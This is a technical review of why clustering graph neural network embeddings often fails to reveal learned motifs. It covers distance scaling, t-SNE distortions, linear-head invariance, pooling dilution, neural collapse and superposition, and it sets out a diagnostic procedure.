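K-means uses straight-line distance, so the coordinates that vary most dominate. Suppose a graph embedding has two unrelated coordinates: the graph's size, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a coordinate that is 1 for the half of the graphs that contain a house and 0 for the rest. Size has a variance of 833, and the house coordinate has a variance of 0.25. With two clusters, k-means will separate small graphs from large ones, which removes 625 of the variance, and the clusters will not reflect which graphs contain a house.

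Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1. Splitting by size now reduces the variance within clusters by 0.75, and splitting by house reduces it by 1, so the best solution separates graphs with a house from graphs without one. K-means may still return the split by size if it starts near that solution, because small movements of the centres don't improve the result. The usual remedy is to run it from many random starts and keep the solution with the lowest total squared distance.

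Rescaling also magnifies coordinates that contain only noise. Accuracy does not indicate the right scale, because changing the scale inside a network can leave all its predictions the same.

Another option is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With sum pooling, the embedding for one copy of nitromethane is (6,10,12), and the embedding for two separate copies is (12,20,24). The straight-line distance between them is 16.7, but the cosine distance is zero. Ignoring length is useful when size is irrelevant to the class, but on STARS, where the class depends on a count, it could remove the difference between classes.

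### The layer

On BA-Shapes, k-means recovered 3, 2, 4, 5 and 3 concepts in successive layers when run on the full vectors, and 5, 5, 5, 6 and 4 after t-SNE. The differences of one concept in the last three layers may be chance, but the first two layers seem to have contained distinctions that k-means missed in the full vectors. A researcher who clustered only the second layer's full vectors would have found two concepts and might have concluded that the network had learned little about houses.

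### Projections that create or hide clusters

Researchers often judge clusters by eye from a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Such a plot can show clear clusters when the data are barely separated. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explained why this happens with t-SNE. The algorithm first converts the distance $d_{ij}$ between two points into an affinity:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

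The scale $\sigma_i$ adjusts to each point to cover roughly the number of neighbours the user chose. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels and leaves the affinities, and therefore the possible plots, unchanged.

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot can show perfectly separated clusters even when the data's silhouette score is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between members of the same group and 9 between members of different groups. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004, but t-SNE can produce the same plot from both datasets. Bergam and colleagues also constructed an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, with much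 weaker clusters but a nearly identical t-SNE plot. UMAP also produced similar clusters for the real dataset and the impostor, though in different positions.

Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which lowers the silhouette score but has little effect on t-SNE. If a t-SNE plot shows clear clusters but the silhouette score is low, the plot may be exaggerating a trivial difference, or noise may be obscuring real groups.

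t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. They then added one point at the mean of the data. In so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. PCA did not have this problem. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

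Clusters in a UMAP plot also look tight partly because of the method. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes clusters more compact. On BA-Shapes, UMAP showed stronger clusters than t-SNE for the same node embeddings.

Biologists disagree about whether such plots are worth using. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the plots are counterproductive for exploring it. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the plots don't preserve distances but can still show which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class. If Lause, Berens and Kobak are right, a plot of graph embeddings can give some evidence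 about neighbours, but very little about how far apart the groups are.

If expected clusters are missing from a plot, it is possible to find out which step lost them. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, use the fact that t-SNE and UMAP both build a weighted graph of neighbours before arranging the points. For each point $i$, they calculate the share of its neighbour weight that goes to points with the same label:

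$$\text{precision}(i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in N(i),\ y_j=y_i}w_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in N(i)}w_{ij}}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each link, and $y_i$ is the label, such as the presence of a motif. A second measure, recall, is based on how many of the points with the same label are among the neighbours. If precision is low, the neighbour graph already mixes the labels, and we can't expect the arrangement step to separate them. If both measures are high and the plot still shows no clusters, the arrangement step is probably the cause.

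### Low silhouette scores in working networks

Three recent studies measured separation or neighbourhoods in trained networks. Each used a different kind of embedding, so their results are not directly comparable.

NuGraph2 is a graph neural network for neutrino physics in which each node is a "hit", a pulse of charge on a detector wire. It separates neutrino hits from background with 98% accuracy and assigns hits to five particle classes with 95% accuracy. In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) reduced the node embeddings to 30 dimensions with PCA and calculated silhouette scores, using the true classes as the groups. After the last round of message passing, the scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.012, which is practically zero.

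Voetberg and colleagues also plotted the first two principal components and acknowledged that the plots and silhouette scores did not fully agree. They wrote that the smaller classes, such as "diffuse", stood out as clusters only in the last two rounds of message passing. But the silhouette score for diffuse hits was 0.0121 before any message passing and 0.0118 at the end. With scores this close to zero, changes of a few thousandths are weak evidence that clusters formed or dissolved.

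Single-layer probes were more informative. One learned to recognise hits from two track-like particle types, and another learned to tell the two types apart. Their losses fell early in message passing and had roughly levelled off by the second round. The embeddings therefore contained readable information about tracks despite the tiny silhouette scores.

A third probe, for Michel electrons (the rarest class), also did not get worse in later rounds, although the silhouette score for that class fell from 0.0098 to 0.0034. This result is less convincing because the probe's loss included only true Michel hits, so a probe could achieve a low loss by always predicting "Michel".

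In the second study, *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows*, Feito-Casares, Melgarejo-Meseguer and colleagues (2026) represented devices as nodes and the traffic flows between them as edges, and trained a network to detect attacks. The edge embeddings had a silhouette score of only 0.142, but benign and malicious traffic looked approximately linearly separable in the plots. The same network's node embeddings scored 0.665, so a single silhouette score for the whole network would have been misleading.

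This study is weaker evidence that a classifier can succeed without clusters. The network's attack detection was far from perfect, with an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks detected, of 0.830. Feito-Casares and colleagues also trained the network on a UMAP-based auxiliary objective meant to preserve structure in the projected space, but the score for flows was still low.

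GraphNNK is the only one of the three studies that used graph embeddings. Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, trained a GIN on NCI1, a standard dataset of molecules, and then replaced its linear classifier head with a method based on neighbours. For each test graph, the method finds the 50 nearest training graphs and looks for non-negative weights $\theta_i$ that best reconstruct the test graph's embedding $x$ from theirs:

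$$\min_{\theta\ge 0}\Big\|\phi(x)-\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big\|^2$$

The function $\phi$ maps embeddings into a space defined by a similarity measure. Most of the weights are zero. The method rescales the rest to sum to 1 and uses them to average the neighbours' labels, so a user can see which training molecules led to the prediction.

At the best checkpoint (the saved version of the network that did best on validation data), the neighbour method was 82.7% accurate at epoch 90, compared with 77.9% for the linear head. The nearest neighbours of a graph embedding therefore contained a lot of information about its class. Bolević and colleagues did not run a clustering algorithm, and accurate classification from neighbours doesn't imply separate clusters, because two classes can meet without a gap between them. At the last checkpoint, the neighbour method generally did worse than the linear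 head. The choice of checkpoint may therefore also affect a clustering, even if the head's accuracy hardly changes.

### A diagnostic procedure

A researcher with an accurate network and unreadable clusters can test the possible causes in the following order, ideally on a dataset with planted motifs. All the tests should use the full embeddings, not a two-dimensional projection.

1. Compare the network with two controls. The first is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Message passing gives similar embeddings to nodes with similar surroundings even without training, so if the untrained network produces the same clusters, they come from the input graphs and the architecture. The second control is a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. If its clusters match those of the real network, they don't depend on the task. Clusters that appear only in the real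 network are good evidence that it learned them from the task. It is also worth shuffling the labels when calculating completeness, to find out what score chance would produce. This matters most with few graphs and many clusters, as in GCExplainer's pooling-layer results for Reddit-Binary.

2. Repeat the clustering with different seeds. The adjusted Rand index measures how far two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. If k-means gives different groups from different starts on the same embeddings, it is probably dividing a continuous cloud or using the wrong number of clusters. If the groups are stable for one network but change when the researcher retrains it, they are a feature of that training run and not of the task. If they are stable in both cases but still unreadable, the next thing to check is whether they follow a simple property such as graph size.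 Even stable groups may have no gaps between them, as in the earlier example of the ellipse.

3. Fit linear probes for the known motifs, and test them on held-out graphs both with and without the motif. A probe should also work within a single class, for example by distinguishing grid-only graphs from house-only graphs on Grid-House. If it succeeds only across classes, it may be reading the predicted class instead of the motif. If a probe on the untrained network does equally well, the motif was readable without any learning.

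4. Check the nearest neighbours. For each graph with the motif, the researcher finds the ten nearest graphs and calculates how many of them also contain it. If 30% of all graphs have the motif, about three of the ten neighbours will have it by chance. As with the probes, the comparison should stay within one class, since a network that separates the classes will bring together any motifs that go with them.

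The last two tests are most useful in combination:

| Linear probe finds the motif? | Neighbours share the motif? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The structure is there, and the clustering used the wrong number of clusters, algorithm or scale |
| Yes | No | The motif has its own direction, but larger variation in other directions hides it from distance-based methods |
| No | Yes | Graphs with the motif form curved or scattered groups, which a density-based algorithm might find |
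| No | No | The motif is absent, or present only in a form that neither test can detect |

In the last case, the researcher should repeat both tests on the node embeddings, labelling each node by whether it belongs to the motif. If the tests succeed, the network detected the motif and pooling obscured it. If they fail again, a small non-linear probe can check for a more complicated encoding. If the probe also fails, the network may be classifying the graphs by some other property, such as the number of squares in Grid-House.

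## Why an accurate classifier needs no clusters

A linear classifier head can separate two classes perfectly even if the gap between them is tiny compared with the other differences among the graphs. K-means divides the graphs along the largest differences, whether or not these relate to the label. The classification loss does not make the largest differences match the label, and mean pooling can worsen the mismatch by shrinking the contribution of a small motif. Long training can reduce the mismatch by pulling each class towards a single point, but the resulting clusters match the labels rather than the motifs behind them.

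### What the loss leaves undetermined

Let $h$ be a graph embedding. A linear head computes one score per class, $s=Wh+b$, and cross-entropy depends on the embedding only through these scores. Now multiply every graph embedding by an invertible matrix $A$, and multiply the head's weights by its inverse:

$$W'h'=(WA^{-1})(Ah)=Wh$$

All the scores stay the same, and therefore so do the probabilities, the predictions and the loss. The distances between graphs do not:

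$$\|Ah_1-Ah_2\|^2=(h_1-h_2)^{\top}A^{\top}A\,(h_1-h_2)$$

The matrix $A$ preserves relative distances only if $A^{\top}A$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that $A$ rotates or reflects the space and scales it equally in all directions. Any other $A$ can change which graphs are neighbours, and so which groups k-means finds.

The transformed embeddings could come from a real network with the same architecture. Mean and sum pooling are linear, so multiplying every node embedding by $A$ has the same effect as multiplying the graph embedding by $A$. If the last message-passing layer ends in a linear map, the network can absorb $A$ into that layer's weights. If the layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, $A$ can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number, according to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*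 (2022). Max pooling allows the same two operations, and rescaling a single coordinate is enough to change the clusters.

Most directions in the latent space also have no effect on the head's output. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, which changes along just one direction. The Reddit-Binary network in the GCExplainer experiments had 40 units per layer, so its graph embeddings could vary along the 39 directions perpendicular to that one without affecting the predictions.

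Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such matrices into trained image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, all the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists, was 0.72. The lists therefore shared about 8.4 of their ten members, so about 16% of the neighbours were replaced, rather than the 28% that Cain infers from the overlap. In a second network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images.

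Both networks were small, and the second was only 68% accurate. This matters little for the argument, because the equality $W'h'=Wh$ holds for any network with a linear head. How much the neighbours change depends on the matrix Cain chose, so the figures do not measure how distorted distances are in an ordinary trained network.

### A perfect classifier with the wrong clusters

Suppose 100 molecules have graph embeddings with two coordinates. The first is 1 for mutagenic molecules and −1 for the others. The second is 10 or −10, depending on a property irrelevant to the label. Each of the four combinations contains 25 molecules. A head that uses the first coordinate as its score classifies every molecule correctly.

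K-means with two clusters looks for the split that minimises the total squared distance from the molecules to their cluster centres. Splitting by label puts the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and every molecule is then at a squared distance of 100 from its centre. Splitting by the irrelevant property puts the centres at (0, 10) and (0, −10), which reduces that squared distance to 1. K-means therefore groups the molecules by the irrelevant property, and half the molecules in each cluster are mutagenic.

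Now multiply the first coordinate by 10 and divide the second by 10, and give the head a weight of 0.1 instead of 1.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Graph embeddings | (±1, ±10) | (±10, ±1) |
| Head weights | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Squared distance if split by label | 100 | 1 |
| Squared distance if split by the other property | 1 | 100 |
| K-means groups | Other property | Label |
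| Completeness of the groups | 50% | 100% |

The two networks give identical predictions for every molecule, but a researcher who clustered their graph embeddings would draw opposite conclusions about them. The silhouette score is about 0.95 for both, so it would not help.

One remedy is to whiten the embeddings before clustering, rescaling them so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Whitening cancels the effect of $A$ except for a possible rotation, so both networks would yield the same clusters, but those clusters may not follow the label. In the example, whitening puts the four groups at the corners of a square, where both splits are equally good and k-means could return either. Whitening can also magnify noise. In Cain's digits network, the variance ranged from about 0.015 in one direction to 36.6 in another, so whitening would stretch the first direction about 49 times as much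 as the second.

Linear probes avoid the problem. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that applying any invertible linear transformation to last-layer embeddings leaves a linear probe's loss unchanged, because the probe's weights can adjust just as the head's can. In both versions of the example, a probe would recover the label and the irrelevant property without error.

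Insensitivity to scale makes a probe less informative when there is little data. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if the embeddings have at least as many coordinates as there are examples, no measure that ignores invertible transformations can distinguish one full-rank set of embeddings from another. A probe can then fit any labels on its training data. GCExplainer's pooling-layer comparison probably used 40 units and a few dozen graphs, so a probe would be almost as uninformative there.

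### Why the distances are not arbitrary

The invariance argument shows that the loss permits many different clusterings, but training may still favour some of them. Kornblith and colleagues objected to treating all invertible transformations as equivalent because these transformations can change the course of gradient descent. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns and how quickly.

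They also found that image classifiers trained from different random starts had similar largest principal components, and therefore similar distances between images. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes both positions but does not choose between them.

This evidence is a good reason not to dismiss clusters as artifacts of the coordinate system. But a direction with large variance, such as one that reflects molecule size, can recur in every training run and still be irrelevant to the label.

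### Nine nodes out of a hundred

Mean pooling can produce the same mismatch between classifier and clusters without any unusual scaling. Suppose half the graphs in a dataset consist of 100 base nodes, and the other half have 91 base nodes and a nine-node grid. If base nodes have the average embedding $m$ and grid nodes have $m+\delta$, the graph embedding of a graph with a grid is on average

$$\frac{91\,m+9\,(m+\delta)}{100}=m+0.09\,\delta$$

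The grid moves the mean by 0.09 times the difference between its nodes and the rest. The effect is slightly larger in a real network because message passing also changes the base nodes near the grid.

If the difference is 1 along one axis, the two classes are 0.09 apart. If individual nodes vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2 on this axis, the mean of 100 nodes has a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold halfway between the classes is then 0.045, or 2.25 standard deviations, from each. For a normal distribution, this gives an accuracy of about 98.8%.

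Suppose the graph embeddings also vary on ten other axes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each. These axes could reflect differences between whole graphs, such as how densely their nodes are connected. Averaging over nodes would not remove these differences. The ten axes have a combined variance of 0.9, while the gap between the classes contributes $0.045^2\approx 0.002$, or about 0.2% of the total.

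Splitting the graphs by class would therefore reduce the k-means total by about 0.2%. If the ten other axes are normally distributed, splitting any one of them down the middle would reduce it by about 6%. K-means will make the second kind of split, which divides each class almost equally between the two clusters. The silhouette score for the true classes is about 0.0025, just below the scores of the node embeddings in the neutrino network NuGraph2, which was also highly accurate.

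### Sum and maximum pooling

If all the graphs have 100 nodes, sum pooling multiplies every mean by 100 and changes neither the accuracy nor the clusters. Maximum pooling gives a different result, because the largest value among the nine grid nodes is usually well above the largest value among the base nodes. These are the results on the grid's axis, assuming normally distributed nodes and equal numbers of nodes in both classes:

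| Pooling | Gap between classes | Standard deviation within a class | Accuracy, 100 nodes | Accuracy, 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.02 | 98.8% | 76% |
| Sum | 9 | 2 | 98.8% | 76% |
| Maximum | 0.80 | About 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The gap and the standard deviation are for graphs with 100 nodes. As the number of nodes n grows, the gap in the mean shrinks as 1/n, while the noise shrinks only as 1/√n. This dilution therefore stops k-means from detecting a motif long before it stops the classifier, but it eventually harms both.

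Maximum pooling also improves the clusters, although it can't be used to count motifs. If the other ten axes had the same spread as before, splitting by class would reduce the variance by 0.16, compared with about 0.06 for splitting one of the other axes, so k-means would probably find the classes.

Sum pooling differs from mean pooling when the graphs vary in size. Suppose base nodes are near 0 on the grid's axis, and all nodes are near 1 on another axis. After summing, a grid adds about 9 to the first coordinate whatever the size of the graph, whereas mean pooling would dilute this signal in larger graphs. The second coordinate is roughly the number of nodes. If the number of nodes has a standard deviation of 20, the second coordinate has a variance of about 400, compared with about 20 from the gap between the classes on the first. K-means will then group the graphs by size, while a linear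 head can give the second coordinate zero weight.

Magister and colleagues trained Concept Graph Networks with mean pooling, and their results are only partly consistent with dilution as the cause of the missing structure. In the Grid dataset, the grid makes up about 40% of a typical graph that contains one, so dilution should be mild, and accuracy was 98.6%. (The similarity to the 98.8% calculated above is a coincidence.) In the much larger Grid-House graphs, a grid makes up about 7% of the nodes and a house about 4%. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, although another interpretable network, GIP, reached 100% on the same dataset. The drop is consistent with dilution, but Grid-House also requires the network to combine two motifs, which may be harder for other reasons.

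Some evidence also comes from contrastive learning, where a network learns to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same graph. *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022) analyses a one-layer GCN with average pooling on graphs with some nodes removed. Two altered copies of a ring differed mainly in the few nodes that only one of them kept, and averaging made their graph embeddings very similar. An untrained network also gave similar embeddings to altered copies of a graph from the COLLAB dataset, so the similarity does not depend on training.

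Designers who want accuracy have little reason to choose a pooling method that preserves visible structure. Bahi concludes that a plain sum or mean is hard to beat on many benchmarks. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 pooling methods on 28 datasets in which no method was consistently best. It also cites an earlier finding that assigning nodes to groups at random worked almost as well as learning the groups. Xu and colleagues used sum pooling for molecules and proteins and mean pooling for social networks because these gave better test results.

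### Different graphs with the same embedding

Clear clusters among the nodes do not prevent any of this. Suppose the network assigns every node to exactly one concept and represents it by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that concept and 0 elsewhere. The node embeddings then form perfect clusters, with all the nodes of a concept at the same point. Mean pooling turns them into proportions:

$$\bar q=\Big(\frac{n_1}{n},\ \frac{n_2}{n},\ \dots,\ \frac{n_k}{n}\Big)$$

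where $n_j$ is the number of nodes with concept $j$ and $n$ is the size of the graph. Proportions can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so the graph embeddings may form a continuous spread even though the node embeddings do not.

For example, suppose there are two concepts, "grid node" and "base node". Half the graphs have no grid, and the other half have a nine-node grid attached to a base of 20 to 200 nodes, with all sizes equally likely. The share of grid nodes is 0 in the first half and ranges from 4% to 31% in the second. A threshold at 2% classifies every graph correctly. K-means with two clusters places its boundary at about 9%, the share in a graph of 100 nodes. It therefore puts about 60% of the graphs with a grid in the same cluster as the graphs without one. Someone looking at drawings of the graphs in each cluster would find grids in both, and might conclude that the network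 had not learned to recognise them.

*Rethinking Graph Neural Networks from a Geometric Perspective of Node Features* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that extends this reasoning to nodes that vary within each group. The result concerns node classification, where a network averages the features of a node's neighbours. With enough neighbours, the average is very likely to be close to a mixture of the class centres, weighted by the share of neighbours in each class. The same arithmetic applies to an average over all the nodes of a graph, with concepts in place of classes. However, the proof assumes that the features are independent, and node embeddings from the same graph are dependent because the nodes have exchanged messages.

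Averaging can also give different graphs the same embedding, as it did for one and two copies of nitromethane. A 50-node graph with one five-node house and a 100-node graph with two such houses both have the embedding (0.1, 0.9). If the concept vectors are not one-hot, even graphs with different proportions of concepts can have the same embedding. For example, if the vector for one concept lies halfway between the vectors for two others, a graph made up entirely of the first concept has the same mean as a graph split equally between the other two. K-means would put these graphs in the same cluster although they have no concept in common.

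Dominici, Magister and colleagues (2023), from the Cambridge group, raised this problem in *SHARCS*, which presents a system that learns shared concepts for different kinds of data, such as graphs and images. They argued that the group's earlier concept module could assign the wrong concept to a graph because it had no one-to-one mapping from sets of node concepts to graph concepts. In their example, two graphs with different node concepts received the same graph concept.

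SHARCS adds up the node concepts instead of averaging them, which distinguishes one house from two. It then rescales each total relative to the other graphs in the batch, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and rounds at 0.5 to identify a concept. With ordinary batch normalisation, and before any learned adjustment, a coordinate rounds to 1 if the graph has more nodes of that concept than the average graph in the batch. Graphs with three and five houses might therefore still share a concept. Dominici and colleagues reported that SHARCS had better completeness than a system without shared concepts, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of adding rather than averaging.

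### When training creates clusters

The invariance argument applies only to cross-entropy, but most networks are also trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Since $W$ and $WA^{-1}$ generally differ in size, the penalty favours some versions of the network over others.

Theorists study the effect in an idealised model that treats the embeddings as free variables and penalises large embeddings as well as large weights. In the example with coordinates (±1, ±10), the irrelevant coordinate adds 100 to the squared length of every embedding without improving any prediction. The best solution sets it to zero, which leaves all the molecules of a class at the same point. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, in certain cases, every global optimum of cross-entropy with weight decay in such a model has this collapsed form.

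Papyan, Han and Donoho observed something similar in real image classifiers in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network classifies all its training examples correctly. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes how the last-layer embeddings of each class move towards their class mean, and the head comes to pick the class with the nearest mean. The class means also spread out symmetrically, so the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle.

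Researchers measure collapse by comparing the spread within classes, described by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$, with the spread of the class means, described by $\Sigma_B$. Two common measures for $C$ classes are

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{NC1}}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)}$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances along all the axes and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse. Both are zero for complete collapse, but they can differ enormously. The first takes account only of directions in which the class means differ, and the second includes all directions. For the mean-pooled graphs with a nine-node grid, the first is about 0.1 and the second about 445. A low value of the first measure therefore does not imply that k-means would find the classes.

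Collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. The choice of optimiser also affects the emergence of collapse, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

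### Partial collapse in graph networks

Kothapalli, Tirer and Bruna (2023), in *A Neural Collapse Perspective on Feature Evolution in Graph Neural Networks*, looked for collapse among node embeddings. They generated 1,000 random graphs, each with 1,000 nodes in two equal communities. Two nodes had a 2.5% chance of being joined by an edge if they were in the same community and a 0.17% chance otherwise. Networks with 32 layers learned to assign the nodes to their communities. Both collapse measures fell during training, then levelled off above zero, at higher values than those reported for image classifiers.

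Their explanation comes from an idealised model in which the last layer averages the vectors of a node's neighbours. Suppose the node embeddings had collapsed to $u_1$ for the first community and $u_2$ for the second. A node with a share $s$ of its neighbours in the first community would have the average $s\,u_1+(1-s)\,u_2$. In these graphs, a node has on average about 12.5 neighbours in its own community and 0.85 in the other. One node might have 12 and 1, and another 13 and 0, so their averages would differ even though they have the same label. The network has to keep some variation in the embeddings of their neighbours to produce the same output for both.

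Kothapalli and colleagues proved that exact collapse is possible in this model if all the nodes of a class have the same proportions of neighbours in each class. They proved the converse only under additional assumptions, such as that every node has the same number of neighbours, but they expect it to hold generally. The probability that a graph like those in their experiment meets the condition is below $10^{-187}$. When they constructed graphs that met it and optimised the idealised model directly, the spread within classes fell much further than for ordinary random graphs. They also showed that, for two classes and graphs close to the average random graph, training should still reduce the spread within classes and increase the spread between them, which would account for the partial collapse.

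These experiments used a squared-error loss and node labels, and nobody seems to have published similar measurements for pooled graph embeddings. The same arithmetic suggests that mean pooling would also make exact collapse difficult. If the node embeddings collapsed to a few concepts, the graph embeddings in a class would be identical only if all its graphs contained those concepts in the same proportions. That is impossible when a nine-node grid occurs in graphs of different sizes. Variation in the node embeddings could compensate for this, as could non-linear layers between the pooling step and the head. Maximum pooling is less of an obstacle because a grid can produce the same maximum in a small graph and a large one.

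### Clusters that repeat the label

If the graph embeddings collapsed completely, k-means would find one perfect cluster per class, with a completeness equal to the network's accuracy. Teufel and Friederich expected this outcome, in which the clusters only repeat the labels. On STARS, graphs with three stars would coincide with graphs with four, because both belong to the third class. Drawings of such a cluster would show a mixture of graphs, and a person might see no pattern in them even though the network had detected every motif before discarding the distinction between the graphs. A cluster would correspond to a motif only in tasks like Grid, where a single motif defines the class.

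Incomplete collapse leaves room for differences within a class, such as the separation of grid-only from house-only graphs that Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues found. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that in image classifiers with six hidden layers, NC1 fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at the last hidden layer, while a topological measure of the variability within classes rose. The two measures had a strong negative correlation on three of the four datasets and a weak one on the fourth. This suggests that classes can keep some internal structure even as they become compact relative to the distance between them, at least in image classifiers.

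To look for such structure, a researcher can first check whether the clusters match the predicted classes, and then cluster the graph embeddings of each class separately. This removes the gap between classes, which would otherwise dominate the distances. The remaining differences may be very small, but their overall scale does not affect k-means, and a linear probe can detect a motif from a very small difference as long as the noise in that direction is smaller still. However, k-means can still miss the motifs within a class, because the largest remaining differences may reflect graph size or another property unrelated to the motifs.

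## Several features sharing one direction

Clusters can be hard to interpret because a network has represented several features along the same direction of its latent space. If triangles and squares both shift an embedding the same way, neither has a separate direction that a person could identify. Researchers first studied this sharing, called superposition, in other kinds of neural network, and usually attribute it to a shortage of dimensions. Pertl and colleagues looked for it in small graph networks trained on two artificial datasets, PAIRWISE and CONJUNCTION, and found it even when the network had four times as many dimensions as features.

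### Measuring the overlap

Pertl and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in the latent space that supports a prediction. They find these directions in two ways. For a class $\ell$, they average the graph embeddings of the held-out graphs that have this label and no other:

$$c_\ell=\frac{1}{|S_\ell|}\sum_{G\in S_\ell}h_G$$

This average is the class centroid. For other properties, such as whether a node lies on a triangle, they fit a linear probe $s=w^{\top}z+b$ and use the probe normal, which is $w$ scaled to length 1. The score $s$ rises fastest in this direction.

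They count only features that the network has learned to some extent, meaning those whose probe has an AUC of at least 0.60. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.50, so this threshold is lenient.

Suppose there are $m$ such directions, stacked as the rows of a matrix $C$. Its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank estimates how many axes the features really use:

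$$\mathrm{EffRank}(C)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The superposition index is the number of features per effective axis:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{m}{\mathrm{EffRank}(C)}$$

An index of 1 means that there are as many axes as features, and higher values mean more sharing. The index does not fully capture the angles between features, so Pertl and colleagues add the Welch-normalised overlap (WNO). Let $q$ be the average squared cosine over all pairs of features, and let $r$ be the effective rank, rounded up. Random directions in $r$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/r$, and the lowest possible average is given by the Welch bound, $q_{\min}$:

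$$\mathrm{WNO}=1-\frac{1/r-q}{1/r-q_{\min}},\qquad q_{\min}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{m-r}{r(m-1)}\Big)$$

The result is 0 for the best possible arrangement, 1 for a random one and more than 1 for anything worse than random.

For example, three features in a plane could point 120° apart, or two could coincide while the third is perpendicular to them. In both cases $q_{\min}$ is 0.25 and the random value is 0.5.

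| Arrangement | Effective rank | SI | Average squared cosine | WNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° apart | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Two identical, one perpendicular | 1.97 | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The superposition index is nearly the same for the two arrangements, although two features in the second cannot be told apart by direction. WNO differs between the two arrangements.

Stretching the latent space can change both measures, though rotating it cannot. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 turns the perpendicular centroids (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The classifier head can compensate for stretching, so overlap, like distance, can change without affecting the network's classifications. Patterns that recur across many training runs are therefore better evidence than the overlap in any one network.

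### Sixteen classes and a varying width

Each graph in PAIRWISE is a chain of 20 nodes. Each node has one of 16 types or, with a probability of 10%, no type. A chain belongs to a class if two neighbouring nodes both have the corresponding type, so it can belong to several classes or none. Each class occurs in about 6% of chains. Because every chain has the same shape, differences in graph structure cannot cause the overlap.

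Pertl and colleagues trained GCN, GIN and GAT networks with mean pooling on 2,000 chains, using 16 random seeds. They varied the width of the last hidden layer, which sets the number of coordinates in the embeddings. As the width increased, overlap fell, rose near a width of 16, then fell again. This happened in all three architectures, though the rise was usually smaller in GAT and the curves were smoother in GCN.

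They attribute the peak to two competing effects of width. Extra width gives existing features more room, which reduces overlap, but it also lets the network form new features, which increases overlap. The second effect dominates near a width of 16. The peak usually occurred where the number of learned features stopped growing and the test loss levelled off. The measurement may also contribute to the peak, because features that fall below the threshold in a narrow network are counted only once a wider network learns them.

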